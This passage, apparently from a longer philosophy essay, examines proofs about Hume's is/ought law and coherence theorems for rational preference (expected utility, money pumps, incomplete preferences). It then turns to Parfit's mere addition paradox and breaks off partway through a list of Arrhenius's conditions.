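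Our aims can favour one logic over another even when both meet the pluralist's standard, which is a good reply to the worry that this makes logic optional, as chess is. Suppose that two logics never lead from truths to a falsehood, and that one licenses every inference the other does and more. If we want true beliefs, the stronger logic will give us more of them at no extra risk. Field agrees that we should judge logics by how well they serve our aims in inquiry, but he doubts that there is always a single best one, since those aims can conflict. Gila Sher, a monist, thinks that logic rests on formal laws of reality, in which case its norms don't depend on our choice.

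Pluralism weakens claims about every rational agent most when an argument relies on a disputed step. Suppose a philosopher assumes that a life spent counting grass is worthwhile and derives a contradiction. Classical and intuitionistic logicians will both conclude that it isn't worthwhile. But if the philosopher instead derives a contradiction from the assumption that no better life is open to the man, only the classical logician must conclude that there is one. The intuitionist would also need a way to identify that life. CON is disputed too, because a few logicians, known as dialetheists, believe that some contradictions are true and that in such cases we ought to have inconsistent beliefs. Classical and intuitionistic logicians do agree on the step that the Tortoise refuses to take, since both accept *modus ponens*.

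## Proofs about deriving an "ought" from an "is"

Someone who accepts *modus ponens* still needs premises to apply it to. Suppose the grass-counter will grant any fact about himself, lawns or numbers, but no claim about what he ought to do. A critic who wants to prove to him that he ought to stop counting must then derive an "ought" from premises that contain none. Hume's law is the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows logically from premises only about what is. If the law is true, the critic can't succeed, and a theorem of arithmetic can't by itself entail anything about how the grass-counter should live.

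### Hume's paragraph

Hume, in Book III, Part I of the *Treatise*, attacks philosophers who thought that right and wrong consist in eternal relations among things, the same for every rational being, and that morality could therefore become as certain as geometry or algebra. He complains that none of them has advanced a single step in such a demonstration. He also gives the counterexample of an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling, overtops its parent and kills it. The sapling is related to the oak as a murderous child is to a parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling guilty. Hume concludes that we can't have discovered that parricide is wrong just by comparing relations. The obvious reply is that the child chooses to kill, but Hume answers that the choice only causes the act and leaves the relations as they were. This is not very convincing, because his opponents can count killing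 someone knowingly among the relations that matter.

Hume ends the same discussion with his famous paragraph on "is" and "ought". He says that every writer on morality he has met begins by proving that God exists or by making observations about human affairs, using "is" and "is not". Then, without warning, every sentence contains "ought" or "ought not". Since "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume wants the writer to explain how this relation can be deduced from entirely different ones, which seems to him "altogether inconceivable".

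Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant that nobody could give the explanation or only that nobody had. The philosopher Charles Pigden, who has written about the paragraph since the 1980s, reads it in *Hume on Is and Ought* as a point about logic alone. Hume's readers took it for granted that the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, which would explain why he doesn't argue for the point. On Pigden's reading, Hume thought he had already shown that no interesting moral claim is self-evident to reason, and the paragraph was meant to stop his opponents from deriving morality from self-evident premises about something else.

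In the twentieth century, Karl Popper and R. M. Hare defended versions of Hume's law, while Philippa Foot, John Searle and Alasdair MacIntyre rejected it in some form. The logician Arthur Prior defended it in 1949 but attacked it in 1960.

### Logic with no other premises

If all the critic's premises are logical truths, he will fail, because logical truths entail only other logical truths. A logical truth is true under every interpretation of its non-logical words, and an argument is valid if every interpretation that makes its premises true also makes its conclusion true. So anything that follows from logical truths is also true under every interpretation.

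"The grass-counter ought to develop his talents" does not follow from logic. If it did, it would stay true whatever its non-logical words meant, but it is plainly false if "develop his talents" means "strangle his clients".

A few "ought" sentences are true under every interpretation. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, gives "ought" a fixed role, much as ordinary logic does with "and". In the standard version, "it ought to be that p" is true when p holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world in which things are as they should be. Since "p or not p" holds in all worlds, "it ought to be that the man either counts grass or doesn't" is a logical truth, but he satisfies it whatever he does. "If he ought to count grass, then he may" is also a logical truth, but it leaves open whether he ought to.

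This argument covers only logic. "Seven and five make twelve" isn't a logical truth in the same sense, because reinterpreting "seven" could make it false. Claims about lawns aren't logical truths either. Once the critic adds premises like these, it is harder to say what Hume's law rules out.

### Prior's dilemma

Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, attacked the law with arguments so simple that nobody disputes their validity in classical logic. The best known are a pair:

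- Adding: tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore, either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Eliminating: tea-drinking is not common in England. But either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Prior argues that an "ought" follows from an "is" whether or not the "either... or" sentence is a moral claim. If it is, the adding argument draws a moral conclusion from a premise that is only about tea. If it isn't, the eliminating argument draws a moral conclusion from two premises that aren't moral.

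Hume's law is about which arguments are valid, and valid arguments can have false premises. So it doesn't help to point out that one of the eliminating argument's premises is false because the English do drink tea.

Another of Prior's examples is less frivolous. Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too. People use facts like this all the time to work out whom a duty applies to.

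One response is to blame classical logic for allowing a conclusion to introduce irrelevant material. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, mentions relevance logics, in which one sentence can entail another only if they share a component sentence. That requirement alone doesn't block the adding argument, since "tea-drinking is common in England" occurs in both the premise and the conclusion. But relevance logicians usually reject the form of the eliminating argument, because together with adding it would let them derive anything from a contradiction. They can therefore escape the dilemma by saying that the "either... or" sentence isn't moral. Some logicians go further and require every concept in the conclusion to occur in the premises, which blocks adding too.

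Pigden objects that all these logicians have to give up plausible principles. If you know your keys are either in the drawer or in the car, and you find they aren't in the drawer, you conclude that they're in the car. It would be odd to give up this inference in general to protect a thesis about morality.

### Hedgehogs

Pigden keeps classical logic and changes Hume's law. He replaces the moral claim in Prior's conclusion with one about hedgehogs. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. If Prior has shown that we can derive an "ought" from an "is", he has also shown that we can derive a conclusion about hedgehogs from a premise about tea-drinking.

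According to Pigden, the new word in the conclusion is vacuous, meaning that we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. In the adding argument, we could just as well write that all New Zealanders ought *not* to be shot. In the eliminating argument, we can't change "ought" in the conclusion alone, but it already occurs in a premise. Pigden proves that in ordinary predicate logic a non-logical word can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it also occurs in the premises. Applied to "ought", this gives a modified Hume's law, that we can't get a non-vacuous "ought" from an "is".

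In the argument about undertakers, it matters whether we replace "ought" throughout or only once. If we replace only the last "ought", we get "if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers are reverent", which doesn't follow. Prior therefore thought that this "ought" affected the argument's validity. But if we replace both, as in "if church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs", the argument is still valid. Pigden thinks replacing both is the right test, since even the letters in "p or not p" would count as affecting its validity if we replaced them one at a time.

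Pigden accepts in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that his proof applies only if "ought" is not itself a logical word. Deontic logicians treat it as one, so he has to deny that deontic logic is really logic. Gerhard Schurz doesn't deny this. He proves that, across a wide range of deontic logics, if the premises contain no "ought", whatever comes after "ought" in the conclusion can be replaced without making the argument invalid. If the conclusion mentions how New Zealanders ought to be treated, for example, it would follow just as well if it said they ought to be pampered. However, Schurz has to start with a list of which words are normative, and people on opposite sides of an alleged counterexample often disagree about what belongs on that list.

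If Pigden is right, we can learn little about morality in particular from the law. Some philosophers have used it to support non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express feelings or commands and aren't true or false in the ordinary way. If "promise-keeping is right" just means "Hurrah for promise-keeping!", we would expect it not to follow from any facts. But Pigden replies that we don't need this explanation, because conclusions about hedgehogs don't follow from premises that leave hedgehogs out either, and nobody thinks that statements about hedgehogs merely express feelings.

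### Russell's barriers

Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* takes another approach, which allows "ought" to be a logical word. She starts from other barriers, where conclusions of one kind don't seem to follow from premises of another, such as universal claims from particular ones. Hardly anyone disputes these barriers, yet each has counterexamples just like Prior's. For example, "Burgess fled to Russia" entails "either Burgess fled to Russia or all the Cambridge spies did", which looks like a universal claim. We don't usually take this to show that particular facts can establish universal claims. Russell wants one account that covers every barrier.

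She works with models, which are miniature situations that determine whether each sentence is true. For each barrier, there is a kind of change to a model that can make the conclusion false but not the premises.

| Barrier | Change to the model | A premise that stays true | A conclusion that may become false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular to universal | Add more individuals | Burgess fled to Russia | All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia |
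| Past to future | Swap the actual future for another possible one | It rained yesterday | It will rain tomorrow |
| Actual to necessary | Add more possible worlds | It is raining | It has to be raining |
| Impersonal to indexical | Change who is speaking, or where | Burgess is a spy | I am a spy |
| "Is" to "ought" | Change which worlds are ideal | Tea-drinking is common in England | All New Zealanders ought to be shot |

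In Russell's treatment of Hume's law, a model contains some possible worlds, one of which is the actual world and at least one of which is ideal. She calls a sentence normative if it can go from true to false when we change only which worlds count as ideal and leave everything that happens in each world the same. This definition doesn't depend on whether the sentence contains the word "ought", so she needs no list of moral words.

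The proof takes four steps.

1. Start with premises that no change of ideals can turn from true to false.
2. Suppose that they are all true in some model, and that changing the ideals in that model can give us one in which the conclusion is false.
3. By step 1, the premises are still true after the change.
4. So there is a model with true premises and a false conclusion, and the argument is invalid.

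Step 2 is an assumption that doesn't always hold, so the theorem has an exception. Premises that aren't normative never entail a normative conclusion *unless* the conclusion stays true, in every model of the premises, however we change the ideals.

Russell explains why she needs the clause using David Lewis's story about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest. One throws thunderbolts and the other showers manna. Both know every truth that doesn't depend on who is speaking or where. It seems that neither can deduce "I am the one who throws thunderbolts", because that would be true if one god said it and false if the other did. But if all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "if I am a god, I live on a mountain". This conclusion is about the speaker, but it follows from a premise that isn't, because the premise guarantees that the conclusion is true whoever says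 it.

The clause also covers Prior's adding argument, which is valid. His "either... or" sentence is normative by Russell's definition, because a change of ideals could make it false in a model where the English don't drink tea. It follows from the premise about tea only because, once tea-drinking is common, the sentence is true whatever is ideal. The eliminating argument goes from an "ought" to an "ought". Its two premises are normative when taken together, because a change of ideals can make at least one of them false.

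An earlier version of the theorem needed no such clause. In *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), Greg Restall and Russell used a stricter definition of "normative". A sentence qualified only if, whenever it was true, some change of ideals could make it false. Prior's "either... or" sentence doesn't meet this standard, and it isn't descriptive either, so their theorem didn't apply to it. Peter Vranas objected that the sentence is equivalent to "if tea-drinking is not common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot". We would expect someone to need just this sort of moral premise to get from facts about tea to a conclusion about shooting people. Schurz objected that the theorem didn't cover arguments that combine "ought" with "can". Russell's newer definition meets both objections, but it requires the theorem to include the limiting clause.

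### How much the clause lets through

Every valid argument from non-normative premises satisfies the clause, because if the premises stay true under every change of ideals, so does whatever they entail. The theorem therefore can't count against any valid argument, and the clause may seem to defeat the theorem's purpose. Russell's defence is that the exceptions aren't arbitrary. We expected a barrier because we thought that the norms could vary while the facts stayed the same, and the clause applies exactly where, given the facts, a change in the norms would not affect whether the conclusion is true.

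We can also show that, in Russell's logic, non-normative premises entail that q ought to be the case, where q has no moral content, only if they entail that q is necessarily the case. Suppose the premises do entail that q ought to be the case. Take any model in which they are true, pick any world in it, and make that the only ideal world. The premises are still true, so it must still be true that q ought to be the case, which means that q holds in the world we picked. We could have picked any world in the model, so q holds in all of them. By the same reasoning, the premises entail that it is *not* true that q ought to be the case only if they entail that q is impossible.

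It is possible for the grass-counter to stop counting or to carry on. In this logic, no set of facts that leaves both possibilities open can entail that he ought to stop, or that it is not the case that he ought to stop. This remains true however many theorems his critic adds to the premises.

Russell extends the approach in her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), where she argues that the case for Hume's law is as strong as the case for the other barriers. Pigden (2025), who holds a rival account, says in his review that her proof doesn't support the idea that value claims aren't factual. We can't derive value claims from facts for essentially the same reasons that we can't derive claims about the future from claims about the past, and nobody concludes from this that claims about the future have no truth value. People who deny that value claims are factual therefore need a different argument,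 though this doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Squaring the circle

One fairly clear way to get from a necessary truth to a conclusion about what someone ought to do uses the principle that "ought" implies "can". Many philosophers accept this principle, meaning that if you ought to do something, you are able to do it. In 1964 George Mavrodes pointed out that it poses a problem for Hume's law. It implies that if you cannot do something, it is not the case that you ought to do it, so a conclusion about someone's duties follows from a premise about their abilities.

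Suppose the grass-counter has promised a neighbour that he will use only a compass and straightedge to mark out a square lawn with exactly the same area as a round one. If the round lawn has a radius of one unit, its area is π, so each side of the square must be √π. Every length we can construct with those tools from a given unit is a solution to some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution to any such equation, which means √π isn't either. So nobody can do what the man has promised. If "ought" implies "can", he has never had a duty to do it, even if neither he nor the neighbour has heard of Lindemann.

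Pigden responds that "ought implies can" isn't a principle of logic, so the argument isn't logically valid. One might also object that "it is not the case that he ought to" isn't really a moral conclusion. Russell replies that this won't work in general, because similar principles, such as the principle that whatever is necessary is permitted, yield conclusions without a "not". She accepts that the argument is valid and counts it as another exception under the limiting clause. If no possible world contains a squared circle, no ideal world does, whichever worlds we treat as ideal.

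Russell's logic also contains the principle that whatever is necessary ought to be the case. So it ought to be that seven and five make twelve, and that nobody squares a circle with a compass and straightedge. As in these examples, facts entail an unconditional duty in her logic only when they already ensure that everyone will comply with it.

Some philosophers reject "ought implies can" because people can make themselves unable to do their duty. If I owe you money and gamble it away, it seems strange to say I no longer ought to repay you. This objection is weaker when the impossibility is mathematical, since nobody ever had the ability to square the circle and then lost it. The grass-counter may owe his neighbour an apology for making a foolish promise, but showing that he does requires a moral premise about promises as well as Lindemann's theorem.

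The theorem doesn't stop him wishing that he could do it. Once he understands the proof, he can hardly go on intending to, so his plans will change. But if he valued having two lawns of exactly the same size for its own sake, he can still value that and regret that his tools won't produce them. He might use different tools, or settle for a square that is accurate to within a blade of grass. The proof limits what he can achieve, and so what he can be obliged to achieve, but it doesn't give him a new final value or show that his old one was a mistake.

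### Entailments that aren't logical

All these proofs are about arguments that are valid because of their logical form. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" isn't valid in this sense, because "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. But anyone who knows what "bachelor" means can see that the premise guarantees the conclusion. Pigden, who uses this example, thinks Hume had no objection to moral arguments of this sort. Hume defined a virtue as a quality of mind that a spectator would view with approval. If he was right, facts about what spectators approve of entail facts about virtue by definition, and Hume's law is still true.

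G. E. Moore denied that any definition like this could succeed. He thought that however fully we describe an act in non-moral terms, someone who understands the word "good" can still sensibly ask whether the act is good. This is a claim about the meanings of moral words, and the theorems about logical form neither support it nor count against it.

A premise can also guarantee a conclusion by metaphysical necessity. For example, if a glass contains water, it must contain oxygen. Many philosophers believe that moral facts depend on other facts in the same way. Pigden says in his review that this wouldn't threaten Hume's law, because a statement linking those other facts to a moral conclusion wouldn't be a truth of logic even if it were necessary.

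In *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, Smithies grants that logic alone doesn't let us derive moral conclusions from non-moral premises, apart from odd cases like Prior's. He nevertheless argues that we can deduce moral conclusions from non-moral premises and come to know them that way. Someone who sees teenagers torturing a cat for fun can conclude that they are doing something wrong without first relying on the principle that torturing cats for fun is always wrong. He says that if we always needed a moral premise, we would need another to support that one, and so on, unless we knew some moral truths without inferring them from anything. Similarly, we infer that a thing is coloured from the fact that it is red, without needing a separate premise about red things.

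Smithies doesn't think that the meaning of "wrong" licenses the inference about the cat, since a sadist could understand the word and disagree. He also doesn't think the inference is justified just because the premise necessitates the conclusion, since an ancient scientist who knew that a glass contained water couldn't deduce that it contained oxygen. Smithies concludes that the facts about the teenagers must themselves be evidence that they are acting wrongly, whereas facts about water weren't evidence of oxygen for the scientist. Someone who doubts this can accept every theorem about Hume's law and also accept that the facts of the grass-counter's life necessitate that it is a waste. On this view, the grass-counter could know all those facts and be no more able to deduce that he is wasting his life than the scientist was to deduce that the glass contained oxygen.

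## Proofs that some preferences or principles cannot be held together

Even if a critic can't derive an "ought" from facts about lawns, he can start from what the grass-counter already wants. If those preferences conflict, the grass-counter has something to correct by his own standards. Economists and philosophers have proved many results about which preferences can be held together, and some of them think these results show how every rational agent must choose.

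### The expected utility theorem

The best-known proof comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. It is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certainty counts as a lottery with only one outcome. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
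- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if it gets the same thing, Z, whenever it misses out.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for sure, and prefers Y for sure to some other gamble between X and Z.

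Philosophers call preferences coherent when they fit together as axioms like these demand. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome *o* a number *u*(*o*), its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If a lottery gives outcomes o₁ to oₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is:

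p₁*u*(o₁) + … + pₙ*u*(oₙ)

These numbers describe only the preferences. If someone is indifferent between a day in the churchyard and a coin toss between the park and the cricket pitch, the utility of the churchyard is halfway between the other two. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the preferences then determine every other number.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step. The theorem is therefore about as certain as a mathematical result can be, but it applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms, so an agent that breaks one of them is not a counterexample.

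Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, complains that writers on AI safety have often overlooked this. These writers cite "coherence theorems" which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Thornley checked these theorems and found that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The Dutch book theorems describe sets of bets that are certain to lose money, but they are about degrees of belief and put no restrictions on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

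### The dealer's offers

We can apply the theorem to rational agents only if we have reason to think they satisfy its axioms. The usual reason is that someone could exploit an agent that doesn't.

Suppose the grass-counter did have the circular preferences described earlier, preferring the park to the churchyard, the churchyard to the cricket pitch and the cricket pitch to the park. He holds a permit to count grass in the park. A dealer offers to swap it for a cricket pitch permit for $1, and he accepts because he prefers the cricket pitch by more than a dollar. He then pays $1 to swap the cricket pitch permit for a churchyard permit, and another $1 to swap that for a park permit. He now has the permit he started with and $3 less, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call such a scheme a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a professor who pays a dean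 $20 for each change of contract and ends up $60 poorer with the job he was first offered.

The simple pump fails if the man knows all the offers in advance. He can see that at the third offer he would swap the churchyard for the park, so accepting the second would leave him with the park and $3 poorer. He would rather keep the cricket pitch, so he accepts the first offer and declines the second. He has spent $1 on a permit he prefers to his old one, and nobody has exploited him.

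Gustafsson accepts this objection, and adds that losing money to someone who knows more than you needn't be a sign of irrationality. He replies with a different scheme, from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). This time the dealer announces every offer at the start, and stops as soon as the man accepts one.

1. Pay $1 and keep the park permit.
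2. Swap the park for the churchyard for nothing.
3. Swap the park for the cricket pitch for nothing.

If the man reached the third offer, he would accept it, because he prefers the cricket pitch to the park. So at the second offer he would be choosing between the churchyard and the cricket pitch, and he would take the churchyard. That makes the first offer a choice between the park for $1 and the churchyard. He prefers the park by more than a dollar, so he pays. He could have kept his permit for nothing by declining all three offers, but he pays because he foresees that he would accept the second.

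The new scheme also avoids a weakness in older money pumps against agents with foresight. Those pumps work only if the man expects to choose sensibly even after he has done something foolish, which he may have no reason to expect. In this scheme, every choice that his reasoning recommends ends his dealings with the dealer, so he only has to expect to choose sensibly as long as he hasn't yet made a mistake.

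A common response is that he should resolve to refuse every offer and stick to it. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness because it applies to actions one at a time. Gustafsson is more critical, arguing that when the third offer arrives, the man prefers the cricket pitch, and only his earlier decision favours the park. If he refuses, he acts against his own preference. If his resolution has changed his preferences so that he now likes the park best, he has given up his circular preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do.

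### Gambles

The argument for independence has the same structure. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since they may get nothing either way. Many people have preferences like these, and some keep them even after learning that such preferences violate independence.

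A dealer could exploit this person. Suppose they are about to roll a die. On a five or six they get nothing, and otherwise they win a ticket that pays $3 million if a coin lands heads, so overall they have a one-in-three chance of $3 million. The dealer announces that he will offer them $1 million for the ticket if they win it, and they know they would sell. Unless they can keep him away, they really have a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which they like less than the original gamble. So they pay him to leave, although they could have kept that gamble for nothing by refusing to sell the ticket.

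Continuity is harder to defend. Someone might prefer two chocolate bars to one and one to sudden death, yet refuse to accept even the smallest risk of death for the second bar. Gustafsson comes closest to a money pump against such a person with a scheme in which they pay a fixed amount to remove an arbitrarily small risk. The dealer does give up something in return, though almost nothing, and Gustafsson admits that paying for this is less obviously irrational than paying for what you already have.

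These arguments need at least three further premises, so none of them is a theorem about rationality in the way that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem about preferences. The first premise is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for nothing. The second is that rational choice depends only on what you can still get, which is how Gustafsson rules out sticking to a plan for its own sake. The third is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force you into irrationality in even one possible situation. Without the third premise, the grass-counter could reply that he has never met a dealer in lawn permits and doesn't expect to. Gustafsson answers that whether people are rational shouldn't depend on luck.

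All three premises are plausible, but they are claims about what is rational. They supply the normative content that the mathematics lacks, as the critic's moral premises did in the arguments about Hume's law. Rabinowicz, who helped design the money pumps, has questioned whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational.

### The egg and the album

The most disputed axiom is completeness. In *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, Sami Petersen recalls that the economist Robert Aumann thought it neither an accurate description of people nor a convincing norm. Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the strong form of independence that the theorem uses all assume completeness.

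Thornley argues that completeness is not trivial, though people sometimes think it is because an agent has to choose something. He distinguishes two ways to have no preference. Suppose someone prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor a long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer the egg. But they may still have no preference, because the dollar is irrelevant to their choice. Thornley calls this second attitude a preferential gap, and completeness forbids it. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly when a test like the added dollar reveals a gap, and argue that finding one needn't show any problem for rational choice.

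A person with a gap in their preferences can lose money. Suppose they have the egg and swap it for the album, which they may do because they don't prefer the egg. They may then pay $1 to swap the album back for the egg. But their preferences don't require them to accept both swaps, and Thornley proposes that they avoid the loss by never choosing anything they like less than something they have already turned down. A person who followed this policy and gave up the egg would refuse to pay $1 to get it back.

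The policy never requires people to act against their preferences, provided that they know which offers are coming, reason backwards and have transitive strict preferences. Suppose someone has turned down X and must now choose between P and Q, and the policy rules out P because they like it less than X. This would go against their preferences only if they preferred P to Q. But then, by transitivity, they would also like Q less than X. They would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, and would have taken X.

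Gustafsson's money pump is meant to force people with gaps in their preferences to pay. The owner of an egg hears offers one at a time, and the dealings end if the owner accepts one.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

He relies on a rule of caution that forbids going on if you might end up with something worse than the present offer and couldn't end up with anything you prefer to it. At the fourth offer, the owner might keep the egg or pay for the album, having no preference between the two. At the third offer, going on therefore risks having to pay for the album and can't lead to anything they prefer to the album, so they take it. At the second offer, they are choosing between the egg for $2 and the album, and might choose either. So at the first offer, going on risks paying $2 for the egg and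 can't lead to anything they prefer to the egg for $1, so they pay the dollar.

An owner who follows Thornley's policy can refuse every offer and keep the egg. Having turned down the free album, they won't pay for it later, so they can safely go on to the later offers. Gustafsson objects that the free album is gone by the fourth offer, and that refusing to pay because they once turned it down is like sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Paying at that point wouldn't be irrational, so they can't rule it out.

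Gustafsson and Thornley are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, while Thornley is arguing against the prediction that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences because they will otherwise lose things they value. For Thornley's purposes, it is enough that agents can follow the policy without losing anything, even if rationality doesn't require it. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports him with theorems meant to show that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid both the money pumps that force them to pay and those that merely allow it. Seamus Bradley reaches a similar conclusion in *Pick the sugar* from a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari.

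One reply is that an agent who follows the policy gradually comes to act as though its preferences were complete, because each refusal settles how it will treat some later option. This may be true of its behaviour over a long enough series of choices. But the policy doesn't determine what the agent chooses at first, so its preferences alone still allow several courses of action.

Gaps in preferences also cause a problem that doesn't involve dealers. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers the principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence for people with gaps across a rich enough range of options.

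For example, someone might score meals for taste and health, and prefer one option to another exactly when its expected score is higher on both. A soup scores 1 on each, a cake scores 3 for taste and 0 for health, and a salad scores 0 for taste and 3 for health. A fair coin toss between the cake and the salad has an expected score of 1.5 on each, so this person prefers the toss to the soup, even though they prefer neither the cake nor the salad to the soup. These preferences satisfy independence, so anyone who finds them absurd has to give up either independence or gaps in preference.

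### Maurice's holidays

John Broome set out a deeper difficulty with transitivity in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His character Maurice would rather stay at home than go sightseeing in Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he would go mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

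These preferences look circular, but Maurice can say that he is comparing four outcomes. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome differs from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, since only the second makes him a coward. If we list the two separately, his three choices no longer form a circle.

However, anyone can say this about any preferences. The grass-counter with his three permits could say that the park he prefers to the churchyard isn't the same outcome as the park he would give up for the cricket pitch. If we allow every such distinction, no pattern of choices violates transitivity. The same move defeats money-pump arguments, because he can say that he dislikes "the park for a dollar when I could have had it for nothing" but likes "the park for a dollar" well enough.

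Broome concludes that transitivity constrains preferences only if something limits how finely we distinguish outcomes. He proposes counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may distinguish his two ways of staying at home because it is reasonable to mind being a coward. Gustafsson adopts much the same rule, and denies that it is rational to care, for its own sake, whether a dealer has exploited you. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of rationality, which would let people care about anything.

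Broome used this against a moderate follower of Hume, who accepts the axioms but denies that any preference is irrational in itself. He argues that the moderate must accept either that reason sometimes requires us to be indifferent between two things or that coherence rules nothing out. A Humean might answer that we should distinguish outcomes wherever the agent cares about the difference. But Maurice does care, and so would anyone else who wanted to defend circular preferences, so coherence would again rule nothing out.

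If Broome is right, coherence assumes somewhat more about reason than economists suppose, but the claims it needs are modest. To show that someone's preferences are circular, we might need to say that it makes no rational difference whether they compared the park with the churchyard or with the cricket pitch. We wouldn't need to say that grass isn't worth counting.

### The grass-counter's ranking

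We only supposed the circle of permits, and nothing in Rawls's description suggests it. His man's preferences would satisfy all four axioms if the utility of an outcome were the number of blades he counts in his lifetime and he preferred whichever lottery had the higher expected number.

- His preferences are complete and transitive because expected numbers of blades are ordinary numbers. Of any two, either one is larger or they are equal, and if the first is at least as large as the second and the second at least as large as the third, the first is at least as large as the third.
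- For independence, suppose X, Y and Z have expected counts of *x*, *y* and *z*. If he gets X with probability *p* and otherwise Z, he can expect *px* + (1 − *p*)*z* blades. If Y replaces X, he can expect *py* + (1 − *p*)*z*. The difference is *p*(*x* − *y*), which is positive whenever *x* is larger than *y* and *p* is more than zero.
- For continuity, suppose X, Y and Z would give him 3 million, 2 million and 1 million blades. A 60% chance of X and otherwise Z is worth 2.2 million, which is better than Y. A 40% chance is worth 1.8 million, which is worse. Other cases work in the same way.

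No dealer can money-pump the man who counts blades of grass, since he never gives up expected blades for nothing. He also doesn't rely on suspicious distinctions between outcomes, because he distinguishes them only by how many blades he counts. A critic who insists that reason requires him to be indifferent to this difference too is claiming that counting grass is not worth caring about, and would need an argument for that from outside the axioms.

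The check above would work unchanged if we replaced "counts" with "burns" or "waters". It would also work for Hume's character who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, as long as we gave the scratch the lower utility. So even if every rational agent must satisfy the axioms, they restrict how preferences fit together and leave the man free to have any final value that we can represent with utilities.

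### One hundred thousand lives

Other proofs start from principles about what is good, so one might expect more substantive conclusions from them. The best-known example is the mere addition paradox, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The version here uses numbers for how well people's lives go, where zero is a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
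|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 others at 1 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Z | 100,000 people at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

The argument takes three steps.

1. A+ is better than A. Everyone in A is better off in A+, and the extra people have lives worth living. The principle here is *dominance addition*: it is an improvement to benefit everyone who already exists and add people whose lives are worth living.
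2. Z is better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng named the principle behind this step *non-anti-egalitarianism*.
3. By transitivity, Z is better than A.

So a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. His own first step was weaker than the one above. He added people without benefiting anyone else, and claimed only that this didn't make things worse.

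The first step is an obvious one to question. We could reject it by ranking populations according to average welfare, which falls from 100 to 2 when the extra people are added. But this view has the ugly consequence that adding one person in agony to population A is better than adding 1,000 people with good lives. Adding the person in agony, at −100, brings the average to about 99.8, while adding the 1,000 people, at 50 each, brings it to 75.

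Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that this trouble isn't limited to averages. A result in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) uses five conditions, roughly as follows.

- If two populations are the same size, welfare in the first is equal, and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- For some number of people, raising them all from lives barely worth living to excellent lives is at least as good as giving one other person a slight benefit.
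- Making the best-off person slightly worse off can be acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to the same level.
- There is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those.
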